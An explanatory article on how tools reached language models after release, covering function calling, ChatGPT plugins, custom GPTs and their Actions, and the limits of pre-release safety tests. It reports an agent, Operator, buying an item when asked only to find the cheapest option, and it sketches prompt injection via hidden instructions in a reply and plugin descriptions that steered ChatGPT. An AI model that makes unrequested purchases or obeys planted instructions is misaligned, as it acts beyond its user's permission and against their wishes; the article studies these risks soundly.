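# The growth of AI tool ecosystems after model release, from function calling to computer use

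## Models, tools and safety tests: the background

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, and in most current versions images, and produces text. Since 2023, developers have connected these models to other software, such as mailboxes, search engines and web browsers, so that a model's output can change something outside the conversation. In this field, a tool is software that a model can call to read, compute or change something outside itself. A tool ecosystem consists of the available tools, the people who build them and the public lists where others find them.

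Safety researchers are interested in this ecosystem largely because it keeps growing after developers have tested a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour and released it. The new tools often come from companies and hobbyists who had no part in the testing. Judging how much this matters requires knowing which part of the work the model does and which part other software does.

### From text to action

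OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the post that announced the first outside tools for ChatGPT, stated that a language model on its own can only "emit text", and that another process has to carry out any instructions in that text.

Suppose a person wants to tell a colleague, Maria, that Thursday's meeting has moved to three o'clock. A model with no tools connected writes a draft. The person reads it, copies it into a mail program, adds Maria's address and sends it. If the draft names the wrong day, the person has a chance to notice before sending it.

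Now suppose the person makes the same request to a system with a send-email tool. Between the person and the model sits a scaffold, the program that feeds the model its inputs, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Two current guides for programmers, OpenAI's *Function calling* and Anthropic's *How tool use works*, describe essentially the same loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model the person's request, along with a description of each available tool. For the email tool, the description gives a name (say, send_email), a sentence on its purpose and the inputs it needs, which are an address and a message.
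2. The model produces a tool call. This is structured text that names send_email and fills in Maria's address and the wording of the message.
3. The scaffold reads the tool call and runs the matching code, which passes the message to a mail server. Only at this point does an email leave.
4. The scaffold sends the model a new request containing the original message, the tool call and the result, for instance the word "sent".
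5. The model produces either a closing reply to the person or another tool call. After another tool call, the scaffold goes back to step 3.

Because the loop can repeat, one request can become a long task. If the person gave only Maria's first name, the model might first call an address-book tool and then send the email on the next round. Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers for some tools, such as web search, so a single request from a customer's program can set off several searches before an answer comes back. But Anthropic says the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that its customers defined and run themselves.

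Sample code in OpenAI's guide shows how little the model has to do with carrying out a tool call. Its send_email function prints the address and message for the programmer and returns the status "sent" without sending any mail. If the function used a real mail server, the model could make the same call and receive the same result, because a model receives a tool's description and output but never its code. A programmer can also put a far more powerful program behind a familiar tool name without changing the model.

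A person can still intervene between steps 2 and 3. The scaffold can hold the tool call until that person approves the message, or it can send the message at once. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) treats this choice as a matter of configuration. (An agent is a system that works through several steps towards a goal, usually with tools.) Voice assistants such as Siri wait for the user at most steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can take many steps on a single prompt, and its user can turn off all permission requests.

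### The model and the deployed system

Training sets a model's weights, the very large collection of numbers that determines how it turns input into output. For a given version of the model, the weights stay fixed while people use it. People use the model as part of a deployed system, which also includes a scaffold, a set of tools, and permissions that limit what the system may do with those tools. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and connections to other applications.

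*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, puts the division into symbols. An agent consists of θ, the weights, and Σ, everything built around them. Σ in turn has four components:

Σ = (p, m, T, g)

where p stands for prompts, m for memory, T for the external tools and the means of calling them, and g for control logic such as scheduling and safety constraints. The survey gives every term a time index, because each of them can change, and it treats the agent's behaviour as the joint product of θ and Σ. Its Σ is wider than a scaffold in the narrow sense, since it takes in the tools. When the tools are the part that grows, it is clearer to count them separately. After a release, θ can remain exactly as the testers found it while T gets longer, and what the whole system does can change as a result.

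A model's instructions, as well as its tools, can affect what it is able to do. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), from the testing organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of a model that cannot carry out cyberattacks on its own. If someone adds the manual for a piece of attack software to its standing instructions, the system may gain that ability without any retraining. The framework therefore calls for auditing the whole system.

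*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "permission" to mean the actions a system is authorised to take with the means it has. An agent might be able to open and read a social media site but lack permission to post, and an email agent might have access to a mailbox but permission only to save drafts. People use the word for two rather different kinds of limit, one trained into the model and the other set in the software around it. The *Playbook* recounts a case from 2025 in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask before irreversible steps such as purchases. A limit in the surrounding software does not rely on the model in this way, so an agent using a mail account with no right to send cannot send email, whatever the model writes.

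### Capability, affordance and action space

A capability is what a model can do when it has suitable means. An affordance is one of those means, and it can be anything in the system's surroundings that lets it act, such as a tool, a login or a budget. To email someone a persuasive message, for example, a model needs both the capability to write it and the affordance of access to a mail account.

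Sharkey and colleagues divide capabilities further, and their division is useful for thinking about tools that arrive late:

- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any affordances whatever.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. A system that is able to browse the web, but has no internet connection, has web browsing among its absolute capabilities and not among its contextual ones.
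- Reachable capabilities add whatever the system could do with further affordances that it can obtain from where it stands. Their example is GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided but could, with a browser, find an online calculator.

On this account, a new tool leaves absolute capabilities unchanged and enlarges the other two sets. This follows from the definitions, because absolute capabilities already include whatever the system could do with any tool that anybody might ever build. For the same reason, nobody can measure absolute capabilities directly. A tester can supply some tools, observe what the system does with them, and infer the rest.

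The action space is the set of things a model can do in the world with the tools and permissions it has. It can be hard to infer from a list of tools, because several tools may allow the same action. Stein points out that ChatGPT can get into a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser tool if the user supplies the login, or through a code-execution tool if the user supplies access tokens. Removing the Drive tool would leave the other two methods available.

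Tools also differ in how much they add to what a model can do. An address-book lookup only reads data. The send_email tool is an action tool, meaning that it changes something outside the model, but it is narrow because it only sends email. A browser is a general-purpose tool that opens an unconstrained environment. An agent with a browser and a logged-in webmail account can send email without an email tool, and it can also shop, fill in government forms or post in public. Adding a browser may therefore enlarge the action space more than adding dozens of narrow tools, which is a reason to be wary of raw tool counts.

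There is no agreed way to classify agent tools. In January 2025 the US standards agency NIST brought together about 140 experts to discuss a taxonomy, and they identified seven possible approaches, including sorting tools by the severity of possible harm and by ease of monitoring. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which reported on the workshop that August, developed two of the seven. One sorts tools by function, into perception, reasoning and action. The other sorts them by whether they can only read or can also write, and by whether the agent works with trusted or untrusted material. Under the second scheme, an agent that answers questions from a company's own documents is at the low-risk end. Computer use, in which a model operates a whole desktop through screenshots and mouse and keyboard commands, is at the high-risk end because the model has broad power to change things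 and is exposed to material that anyone could have written.

### Prompt injection

Untrusted material is a problem because, in step 4 of the loop, the result of a tool call becomes part of the text that the model works from. Prompt injection attacks exploit this by hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them against its user's wishes. The fuller name is indirect prompt injection, which *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) distinguishes from instructions that the user types directly.

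If the system that wrote to Maria can also read her reply, whoever controls that reply can try to steer the system. The reply might contain, in small white type, an instruction to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. If the system can only read, the worst outcome is probably a misleading summary. If it also has send_email, it can forward the messages. Stein makes the same point in terms of action space: access to the open web makes an agent more likely to encounter hostile instructions, and action tools let it carry them out. Developers already knew of these risks. Before launching plugins, OpenAI had people attack the system, and they found ways for plugins without safeguards to perform prompt injection and send fraudulent emails.

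### What a pre-release safety test covers

In a pre-release safety test, a developer or an outside group working with it checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. The testers give a specific version of the model a specific set of tools (sometimes none) and a specific set of tasks. They use the results to reach a conclusion, for instance that the model would give little help to someone planning a cyberattack. The developer describes the tests and the safeguards in a system card, which it publishes at release. OpenAI had already published a system card for GPT-4 when it announced plugins in March 2023.

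Some tests measure what a model can do, and others measure what it tends to do, which Sharkey and colleagues call its propensities. The two kinds can differ in whether they require tools. Testers need only a model's text to judge whether it can write a convincing fraudulent email, but to find out whether it would send one without being asked, they have to put it in a situation where sending appears possible. They can do that with a stand-in tool, much like the function in OpenAI's sample code, that records the attempt and sends nothing.

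Safety results from tests of a bare model may not carry over to the agents built on it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls the assumption that they do scaffold-generalization, and regards it as strong and unsubstantiated. The assumption holds only if the model behaves the same despite differences in its inputs, its outputs, its interactions with the environment and its internal processing. The inputs alone give some reason for doubt. A questionnaire item is short and self-contained, whereas an agent working in a mailbox reads long threads by many writers, mixed with tool results and its own earlier steps. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) likewise argues that safety properties may not transfer from one deployment configuration to another. Experiments are needed to measure how much results change when only the tools change.

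A safety test result can still apply beyond the exact set-up tested. Testers can give a model better tools than the product will have at launch. If the model still fails at the dangerous task, that is evidence that it would also fail with many of the tools somebody might connect later, though the evidence is weaker for kinds of tool the testers did not foresee. How far the result applies therefore depends on which tools the testers connected and which came later.

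### The five interfaces in order

Most of the tools that models gained after release came through five interfaces. Plugins, which OpenAI announced in March 2023, let outside companies describe their services to ChatGPT so that the model could call them during a conversation. Function calling, which OpenAI introduced later in 2023, gave programmers a standard format for describing tools to a model and receiving its tool calls in their own applications. Computer use appeared in October 2024, when Anthropic released a model that could operate ordinary software through the screen, so nobody had to build a special tool for each program. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a tool builder write one program, an MCP server, for use by any AI application that supports the protocol. Browser agents reached the public in 2025 with products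 such as Operator, which carry out tasks on websites, often in accounts where the user has already logged in.

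## Function calling: how a model asks other software to act

Function calling lets a model request an action in a fixed format, so that other software can read the request and carry it out. OpenAI released it on 13 June 2023 for developers building applications on its models. Some of them had already been connecting models to tools for months, by instructing the model how to phrase a command and writing code that searched its replies for one.

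### Tool loops built on plain text

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced a widely copied method in *ReAct*. Without retraining Google's PaLM-540B model, they showed it a few worked examples in which written thoughts alternated with actions and their results. In the question-answering tests, the model could search Wikipedia for a page, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer.

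The results were mixed. On questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages, the model got 27.4% exactly right with access to Wikipedia and 29.4% by reasoning step by step without it. On a fact-checking test, it scored 60.9% with Wikipedia and 56.3% without. The largest gains came in a text game and on a simulated shopping site, where the method beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 and 10 percentage points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed performance on tasks like the text game to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test problems, rather than to the alternation of thought and action. The experiment had still connected an existing model to outside software through instructions alone.

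Others soon made this easy to repeat. LangChain, an open-source library that Harrison Chase released in October 2022, gave programmers ready-made code for linking models to tools. In March 2023 the programmer Simon Willison built a working loop without LangChain, in a few dozen lines of code, and described it in *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*. He instructed the model to put each request on a line beginning with "Action:" and then stop. His script looked for such a line, ran the matching function and pasted the result into the next message.

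Researchers at Meta trained a model to make the calls instead. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a model with 6.7 billion parameters insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text. They ran the calls and kept only those whose results helped the model predict the words that came next. A call at position i survived if

L⁻ᵢ − L⁺ᵢ ≥ τ

L⁺ᵢ is the model's prediction error on the following words when it has both the call and its result. L⁻ᵢ is the lower of its errors with no call and with a call but no result. The threshold τ sets how much a call has to reduce the error. The researchers then trained the model on the text with the calls that met this threshold left in. On three sets of statements with a missing fact, the trained model beat the best version of the same model without tools by between 5.2 and 18.6 points. It also beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger.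 Its five tools were a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search, a calculator, a calendar and a translator, none of which could change anything outside the model.

Auto-GPT went further by running GPT-4 in a loop towards a goal the user had set, with access to the internet and to files. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) reports that Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, put the program on the code-sharing site GitHub sixteen days after OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. People used Auto-GPT and its imitators to research products and to write and test software. The article also describes BabyAGI, a similar program by the investor Yohei Nakajima. Its original version only produced text, but other developers soon made versions that acted on the internet.

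By 15 April, Auto-GPT had 67,717 stars on GitHub, according to *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases* (2023). Trendshift's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* showed about 188,200 in November 2026. A star is a kind of bookmark, so these figures measure interest better than use. The April count shows how quickly outsiders built a popular tool loop around a new model with only ordinary text access to it.

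### The June 2023 release

This kind of loop breaks when the model words a command in a way the code does not expect. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) replaced the improvised formats with a fixed one. The format uses JSON, a common text format for passing named values between programs, and JSON Schema, a standard for describing which values a piece of JSON may contain. OpenAI called tools "functions" at the time.

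Take a function that looks up the weather. The developer describes it to the model like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_current_weather",
  "description": "Current weather for one place",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {"type": "string"},
      "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

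The schema allows two inputs. The model must supply a location, which can be any string of text. It can also supply a unit, which must be one of the two listed words.

Kirenz, in *OpenAI Function Calling*, tried a function of this kind with gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, one of the models OpenAI released that day. For a question about Stuttgart, the model returned a call with one argument:

```json
{
  "name": "get_current_weather",
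  "arguments": "{\"location\": \"Stuttgart\"}"
}
```

At this point nobody has looked up any weather. The developer's code has to read the arguments, decide whether to go ahead and run the function. In Kirenz's test the function returned a result that included these values:

```json
{
  "temperature": "16",
  "unit": "celsius",
  "forecast": ["sunny", "windy"]
}
```

The model had left out the unit, so the function's code supplied Celsius. The developer's program then sends this result back to the model, which can use it to write a plain-language answer. When Kirenz sent the model only "hi!" with the same function available, it replied with a greeting and didn't call the function.

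The sample code in OpenAI's *How to call functions with chat models* (2023) checks that the function named in the model's call exists before running it, and prints an error if it doesn't. A developer could add other checks at the same point, such as a spending limit or a list of approved email addresses.

### A new version of the model

Besides changing the interface, OpenAI had given gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 extra training, called fine-tuning, to recognise when a request needs a function and to respond with JSON that matches the function's description. On the day of the release, Willison (2023) described the result as effectively the ReAct pattern with models fine-tuned to execute it.

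The June release is a poor example of an unchanged model gaining new tools, because the weights changed too. Auto-GPT is a better example because it began with the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March. Applications that used the general name gpt-4 were due to switch to the June version automatically on 27 June, unless their developers specified the March version, gpt-4-0314.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. This probably overstates any loss of ability, because half the numbers were prime and the June version scored about 50% by calling almost all of them composite. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning when asked to. On a related counting task, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers changed between the two versions.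 *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues found disagreement rates of only 2.8% and 7.0% when they put questions to the same version twice.

The June version of GPT-4 was also less likely to answer sensitive questions, so not all the changes suggested greater risk. The comparison also does not show that training for function calls caused the changes, because OpenAI had made the new models easier to steer with instructions at the same time and did not publish the training details.

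OpenAI's announcement mentions no new system card or other safety report for gpt-4-0613, and the system card it published in March described an earlier version of the model. In a note added on 20 July, the company wrote that it looks at "a large number of evaluation metrics" before releasing a model version, and that some tasks may get worse even when most metrics improve. It named refusal behaviour among the things it was trying to improve, but gave no safety results. OpenAI may have run safety tests without publishing the results.

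Models can still change while keeping the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarises a 2026 experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Structured output and code execution

People sometimes confuse function calling with structured output, in which the model's reply must fit a schema but no software has to act on it. The two use much the same mechanism. The day after the release, Willison highlighted a program by Kyle McDonald that described a function to gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 solely to extract data from Los Angeles police press releases. The program took the arguments as its data and never ran a function. Such use does not expand the model's action space, even though the output looks exactly like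 a tool call.

In 2023, the model could return arguments that broke the schema. OpenAI now offers a strict mode that reliably makes arguments fit the schema, but a call that fits can still be wrong. In OpenAI's worked example, a user asks for a weather report for Toronto, and the developer's settings force the model to use a multi-day forecast function. The model sets the forecast length to one day, although the user never gave a number.

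In code execution, the model writes a program and other software runs it, usually in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the program can reach. With an ordinary function, the developer has written the program in advance and the model supplies only the inputs. A model can call a weather function with a nonsensical location, but it cannot use that function to send an email or delete a file.

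### When one argument opens a whole system

This distinction stops working when the input to a function is itself a program. OpenAI's June announcement included an example function, sql_query, whose only argument is a query in the database language SQL. The worked example has a similar function, ask_database. According to its description, the model should use it to answer questions about music. The function's code passes the model's query to a sample database of albums and tracks. SQL can delete tables as well as read them, and nothing in this code would stop a query that deleted one.

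OpenAI warned that generated SQL can be high-risk in live applications because models are not perfectly reliable at writing it. Programmers still copied the design. In August 2023, Microsoft's *Dynamic Sqlite queries with OpenAI chat functions* showed developers how to build it into a conference app.

Willison's script from March contains an even plainer case. Its "calculate" tool is described as running a calculation and returning a number, but the code behind it is a single line that evaluates any Python expression, which can do far more than arithmetic. Technofile reused the script in *How to Build a ReAct AI Agent with Claude 3.5 and Python* and called this part "very vulnerable to code insertion attacks". A function that accepts a shell command (a line typed at a computer's command prompt) goes further, letting the model read and delete files, install software and contact other machines,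 as far as the user account allows.

Each of these would appear on a list of tools as one entry with one argument, just like a weather function that takes only a location. In the schema, a city name and a shell command are both strings. The action space depends on what the code does with the string and on the code's permissions. Developers can narrow it, for example by connecting ask_database through a read-only account. OpenAI also now lets them attach a grammar, a set of formal rules about which strings are allowed, to tools that take free text. But somebody who sees only the tool's name and description cannot tell whether the developer has done either.

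### The confirmation step

In its June announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that tool use carried unsolved risks. It cited a demonstration in which untrusted data in a tool's output led a model to perform unintended actions, a problem Willison identified as prompt injection. OpenAI advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to have the user confirm any action with real-world impact, such as sending an email, posting online or making a purchase.

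The interface did not enforce this advice. A developer receives the same tool call whether or not the application asks the user anything, and OpenAI's own ask_database example runs each query immediately. There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision to the developer, who knows whether send_email sends an email or only saves a draft. OpenAI cannot know this because it does not have the function's code. But protection then varies between applications, and two shopping assistants that use the same model could differ in whether they ask before spending money.

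Auto-GPT, a program from the company Significant Gravitas, already had a confirmation step. According to its instructions, the user had to type "y" to authorise each command. A user could also approve a number of commands in advance, or start the program in a continuous mode that asked for no approval. The instructions included the command for turning on continuous mode, but called the mode potentially dangerous and advised against using it.

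Confirmation also works only if the user understands the request. In OpenAI's example, a user asks which album has the most tracks, and the model writes a query that joins two database tables, counts the tracks for each album and finds the highest count. Few users of a music app could tell whether such a query was safe. A read-only database account would probably protect them better than asking them to approve each query.

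### From functions to large tool sets

In late 2023 OpenAI renamed functions "tools", according to Kommunicate, a company that makes customer-service chatbots. The new name also covered features that customers had not written themselves, such as web search. Kommunicate describes OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's versions of function calling as essentially the same.

Anthropic's *Claude can now use tools* announced general availability of tool use for the whole Claude 3 family. The Decoder's *Anthropic makes its Claude 3 family more versatile through tool use* (2024) reported it on 31 May 2024, almost a year after OpenAI's release. Google's cloud service began offering the feature to its customers the same day, according to Bardoliwalla's *Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and tool use are generally available* (2024). Those customers had been able to try Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model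 at the time, since April, so tool use reached general release after people had begun using the models.

Researchers were meanwhile training open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to call functions. *TOOLVERIFIER* (February 2024), a paper on getting models to use unfamiliar tools, cites several such models from 2023. They include NexusRaven, a function-calling model that businesses may use freely, and ToolAlpaca, trained on about 3,000 simulated cases. Whoever runs a downloaded model controls the whole loop, so no provider can refuse a request or withdraw access.

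Models in late 2026 still use the same basic exchange of description, call and result, but they work with far larger sets of tools. This has created a problem, because tool descriptions take up space in the model's input. In an example from Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the descriptions for five workplace services, including GitHub and Slack, use about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text) before the model does any work. Anthropic also says that Claude becomes much worse at choosing the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 available. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 at the start of a turn.

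Both companies now provide tool search. The model starts with a way to search a catalogue, and the system loads a tool's full description only when a search finds it. Anthropic says that this typically loads three to five tools per request, cuts the space tool descriptions take up by more than 85%, and keeps tool choice accurate across thousands of tools. Tool search largely removes the rough limit that falling accuracy had put on how many tools it made sense to connect to one model. The tools loaded at the start of a task may now be only a small part of what the model can use before the end.

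Models have also begun to call tools from code. In the original loop, every call required another trip through the model. Claude can now write a program that makes the calls from a sandbox, which Anthropic calls programmatic tool calling, as LiteLLM's *Anthropic Programmatic Tool Calling* explains. If Claude has to check the expenses of 50 employees, for instance, its program can fetch all the records, add them up and return only the names of those over budget. This saves time and tokens. It may also reduce exposure to prompt injection, since text that the program filters out never reaches the model. But a single program can now make 50 calls, and a user who has to approve each one is unlikely to read them all carefully.

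## Plugins and app stores: how outside developers' tools reached ChatGPT users

Function calling serves programmers who build their own applications on a model. ChatGPT users got outside tools through plugins, which OpenAI announced on 23 March 2023, nine days after it released GPT-4 and almost three months before function calling.

A model handles plugins and functions in much the same way, by receiving a description of the tool and producing a request. They differ in who writes the tool, lists it and turns it on. With function calling, an application's developer normally handles all of this alone. There is no public list, and the application's users may never learn that the tool exists. With a plugin, an outside company wrote the tool and ran it on its own servers, OpenAI decided whether to list it in ChatGPT's plugin store, and the user turned it on. The outside company could not know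 which other plugins a user would turn on alongside its own, and OpenAI did not control the code.

### How a plugin worked

A developer who wanted to offer a plugin first needed an API, a set of requests that one program accepts from another. The developer then wrote two files. The first, called a manifest, held the plugin's name, its login method, a link to its legal terms and two descriptions, one for people and one for the model. The second described each request the API accepted and the data that request needed. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) reproduces both files for the travel site Kayak. Kayak's manifest described a search for flights, stays and rental cars, and its API file defined a flight search that took a point of departure.

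At the start of a conversation, the user chose which plugins to enable. ChatGPT then placed those plugins' descriptions in the model's context, the text the model works from. If the user asked for a flight to Lisbon, the model could pick the Kayak plugin based on its description and fill in a request, which ChatGPT sent to Kayak's server.

The rest of the loop was the same as in function calling, but outside developers wrote the tool descriptions. This matters because a model can't reliably distinguish descriptions from instructions.

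OpenAI named twelve companies that had built the first plugins: Expedia, FiscalNote, Instacart, KAYAK, Klarna, Milo, OpenTable, Shopify, Slack, Speak, Wolfram and Zapier. It also ran two plugins itself, a web browser that could only retrieve pages and a code interpreter that ran Python programs.

Zapier mattered more than its single place on the list suggests because its software links other companies' online services to one another. A model connected to Zapier can act in any service the user has connected there. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* (2023) reported that Zapier could reach over 5,000 apps.

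### Safeguards and criticism at the launch

Before the launch, OpenAI's staff and outside partners attacked the system to find its weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. Besides the prompt injections and fraudulent emails, they found that plugins without safeguards could bypass safety restrictions and misuse information ChatGPT sent them. OpenAI said it was using these findings to restrict risky plugin behaviour and show users more clearly when ChatGPT was using a plugin. Its announcement included no figures for how often the attacks succeeded, with or without the safeguards.

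The findings also influenced OpenAI's decision to open access gradually. It admitted users and developers from a waiting list, starting with a small number of developers and subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version.

The code interpreter had a more concrete safeguard, a sandbox without internet access, which prevented a faulty or malicious program from contacting other machines. OpenAI accepted that this made the tool less useful and called it the right trade-off to begin with. It presented third-party plugins as the safer way to connect a model to the outside world, since each one exposed only the requests its developer had defined. That argument is convincing for a plugin that searches for flights but much weaker for Zapier, where the defined requests gave access to thousands of services.

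The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, objected in its newsletter that models could now take risky actions without human oversight. A well-known proposal for controlling advanced AI was to keep it in a "box" from which it could only send text, and the Center argued that plugins set a precedent for giving future systems easy access to the world. It also warned that other developers could attach the same plugins to models with fewer safeguards. This concern had a technical basis, because Iqbal and colleagues later downloaded API descriptions directly from the plugins' servers.

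The objection about oversight was partly right. OpenAI required plugins to ask for confirmation before a request that might alter a user's data, but left each plugin's developer to build that step. The argument that plugins let models out of their "box" came late, because programmers had been connecting models to tools through ordinary text for months. Plugins mainly increased the number of people involved, because users no longer needed to write code and outside companies had a reason to build tools for them.

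About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic gave its model access to Zapier. The Center for AI Safety thought competition had probably pushed Anthropic to do this. The timing fits, but a week is a short time to plan and build such a connection, so Anthropic and Zapier may well have started before the announcement.

### What researchers found in the plugin store

Iqbal and colleagues studied what a malicious or careless plugin could do. They listed the ways plugins, users and the platform might harm one another, and revised the list as they checked it against real plugins. They downloaded the files of the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023, read them by hand, and installed any that looked capable of an attack. By 1 August the store held 799 plugins.

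Some plugins asked for dangerous access. ChatSSHPlug, which managed remote servers, asked users for their password or private key. AutoInfra1 asked users to add its own key to the list of keys allowed to log in. Either plugin's developer could then have taken over the user's machine.

Other plugins received information that users had not meant for them. Magic, which could arrange travel, came with a note that ChatGPT did not need to ask for names or email addresses. But the note covered only what ChatGPT should ask for. When the researchers had mentioned such details, along with health problems, earlier in the conversation, ChatGPT included them in its request to Magic.

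The most distinctive problems came from the plugins' descriptions. AMZPRO helped people write product listings for Amazon, and its description included an instruction to reply in English. Once a user enabled it, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session, even if the user wrote in another language and never used the plugin. Expedia's description included an instruction to use Expedia for any travel question. With two rival travel plugins also enabled, ChatGPT sent the researchers' queries to Expedia without asking which plugin they preferred.

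An unwanted reply in English does little harm, but a hostile developer could have used the same opening to insert a worse instruction. The study is good evidence that such attacks were possible, but it gave examples rather than rates, so it provides little evidence of how common they were. It also did not show that any developer meant harm. Some plugins needed access to conversations to provide their service. PDF Exporter, for example, could hardly have turned conversations into documents without receiving them.

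Iqbal and colleagues called OpenAI's review process "frail". OpenAI prohibited developers from charging for plugins, but the store listed PlaylistAI with a description saying that users would have to pay to continue. OpenAI also banned plugins from sending instructions to ChatGPT in their responses, but a plugin called AI Agents did so in a field named "instructions". Two entries for a plugin called Upskillr had the same files but came from different developers. According to a public post the researchers cited, one reviewer handled all the published plugins.

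They had considered submitting a malicious plugin but decided against it because it might harm users. Their verdict is therefore based only on the plugins OpenAI accepted, with no evidence about those it rejected. Still, a payment demand in a plugin's own description is among the easiest violations to catch.

When the researchers reported their findings, OpenAI replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers answered that users and plugins were also at risk. At least one plugin developer had also reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and OpenAI had not fixed it.

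Review before listing also did not cover later changes to a plugin. OpenAI said it would remove plugins that changed, but the code ran on the developers' servers, where developers could alter it at any time. Iqbal and colleagues recommended that the platform host the code itself and check each update.

### Custom GPTs and their Actions

In *Introducing GPTs* (6 November 2023), OpenAI announced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone could set up for a particular purpose without programming. The builder wrote the GPT's instructions, could add files, and chose its tools. These included OpenAI's own tools, such as web search, and Actions, which connected the GPT to an outside API. OpenAI described Actions as working "like plugins" in a passage that the industry news site Gilbane reproduced.

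OpenAI opened the GPT Store, a public directory of custom GPTs, in January 2024. It ended the original plugins the same year, about a year after launching them, according to the tracking site Killed by OpenAI.

The technology had changed little, but users no longer chose the tools themselves. They had picked each plugin by name, whereas a custom GPT came with whichever Actions its builder had included. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff et al., 2024) found that the interface did not disclose which Actions a GPT used. Builders had often not written the Actions either. The paper classed 82.9% of Actions as third-party, meaning that their web domain did not match that of the GPT that used them.

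The number of custom GPTs rose quickly. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) uses a collection of 349,000, last updated on 19 March 2024. When the researchers revisited a random sample of 16,717, they could no longer find or open 1,813.

Such totals greatly exaggerate the growth in outside tools. Wu and colleagues gathered 119,274 GPTs in May 2024, mostly from unofficial directories, and only 4.6% of them used Actions. By contrast, 92.3% had a web browser, probably because OpenAI's set-up page ticked it by default. They found 4,592 Actions, nearly six times the number of plugins in the store nine months earlier. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI had approved each listed plugin but stated in its policies that it might not review GPTs at all.

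Zapier was again among the most popular connections. Its Action appeared in 5.65% of the GPTs that had any Actions, and offered the ability to "run thousands of actions via Zapier". Wu and colleagues classed it as dynamic because it could load further third-party Actions while in use. Even a complete list of such a GPT's Actions would not have shown everything it could reach.

### What the Actions collected

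Like a plugin, an Action came with a written description of every piece of data it requested. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort these descriptions into 145 types, such as email addresses and search queries. GPT-4o was right about 92% of the time on a sample they checked by hand. They then compared each Action's requests with its privacy policy.

About half of the Actions collected five or more types of data, and a fifth collected ten or more. Among the GPTs with Actions, 9.1% had one that collected security credentials, even though OpenAI prohibited this. Most of these credentials were API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to one another. Only 0.7% of GPTs with Actions collected passwords. One of them, a task manager called Cax TaskPal, asked the researchers for a username and password and said it needed them for OAuth, a login method designed so that users do not have to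 give their password to a third party.

Only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed all the data they collected. The true share may be somewhat higher, since about 13% of the mismatches that the automated comparison flagged were false alarms. It could also be lower, because the method relied on descriptions and would have missed any data an Action collected only while running.

Some of the data went to advertisers. A GPT called Healthy Chef used one Action to suggest recipes from a list of the user's ingredients. Its builder had also added an advertising Action, which received the user's whole query, including health information that the recipe search did not need. All the Actions in a GPT shared one context, so data meant for one could reach another.

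Many builders probably knew little about what they had included in their GPTs. Wu and colleagues found GPTs that still contained sample Actions from OpenAI's set-up page, including a weather lookup and a fictional pet shop. They took this as a sign that many builders were not experienced programmers and that OpenAI should review GPTs more strictly.

### Connectors, apps and plugins again

In 2025 OpenAI added connectors, which let ChatGPT retrieve a user's data from services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. That autumn it introduced apps, which can also show their own buttons, maps or forms inside a conversation. Expedia, Spotify, Zillow and Canva were among the first companies to offer them, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *OpenAI opens app submissions and introduces in-chat app directory for ChatGPT*.

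OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) announced that the company had opened a directory of apps on 17 December 2025 and invited any developer to submit one. The technology site TechCity reported that OpenAI renamed its connectors "apps" at the same time. VentureBeat's *OpenAI now accepting ChatGPT app submissions from third-party devs* noted that OpenAI would review every third-party app before listing it, and that ChatGPT had more than 800 million users by then.

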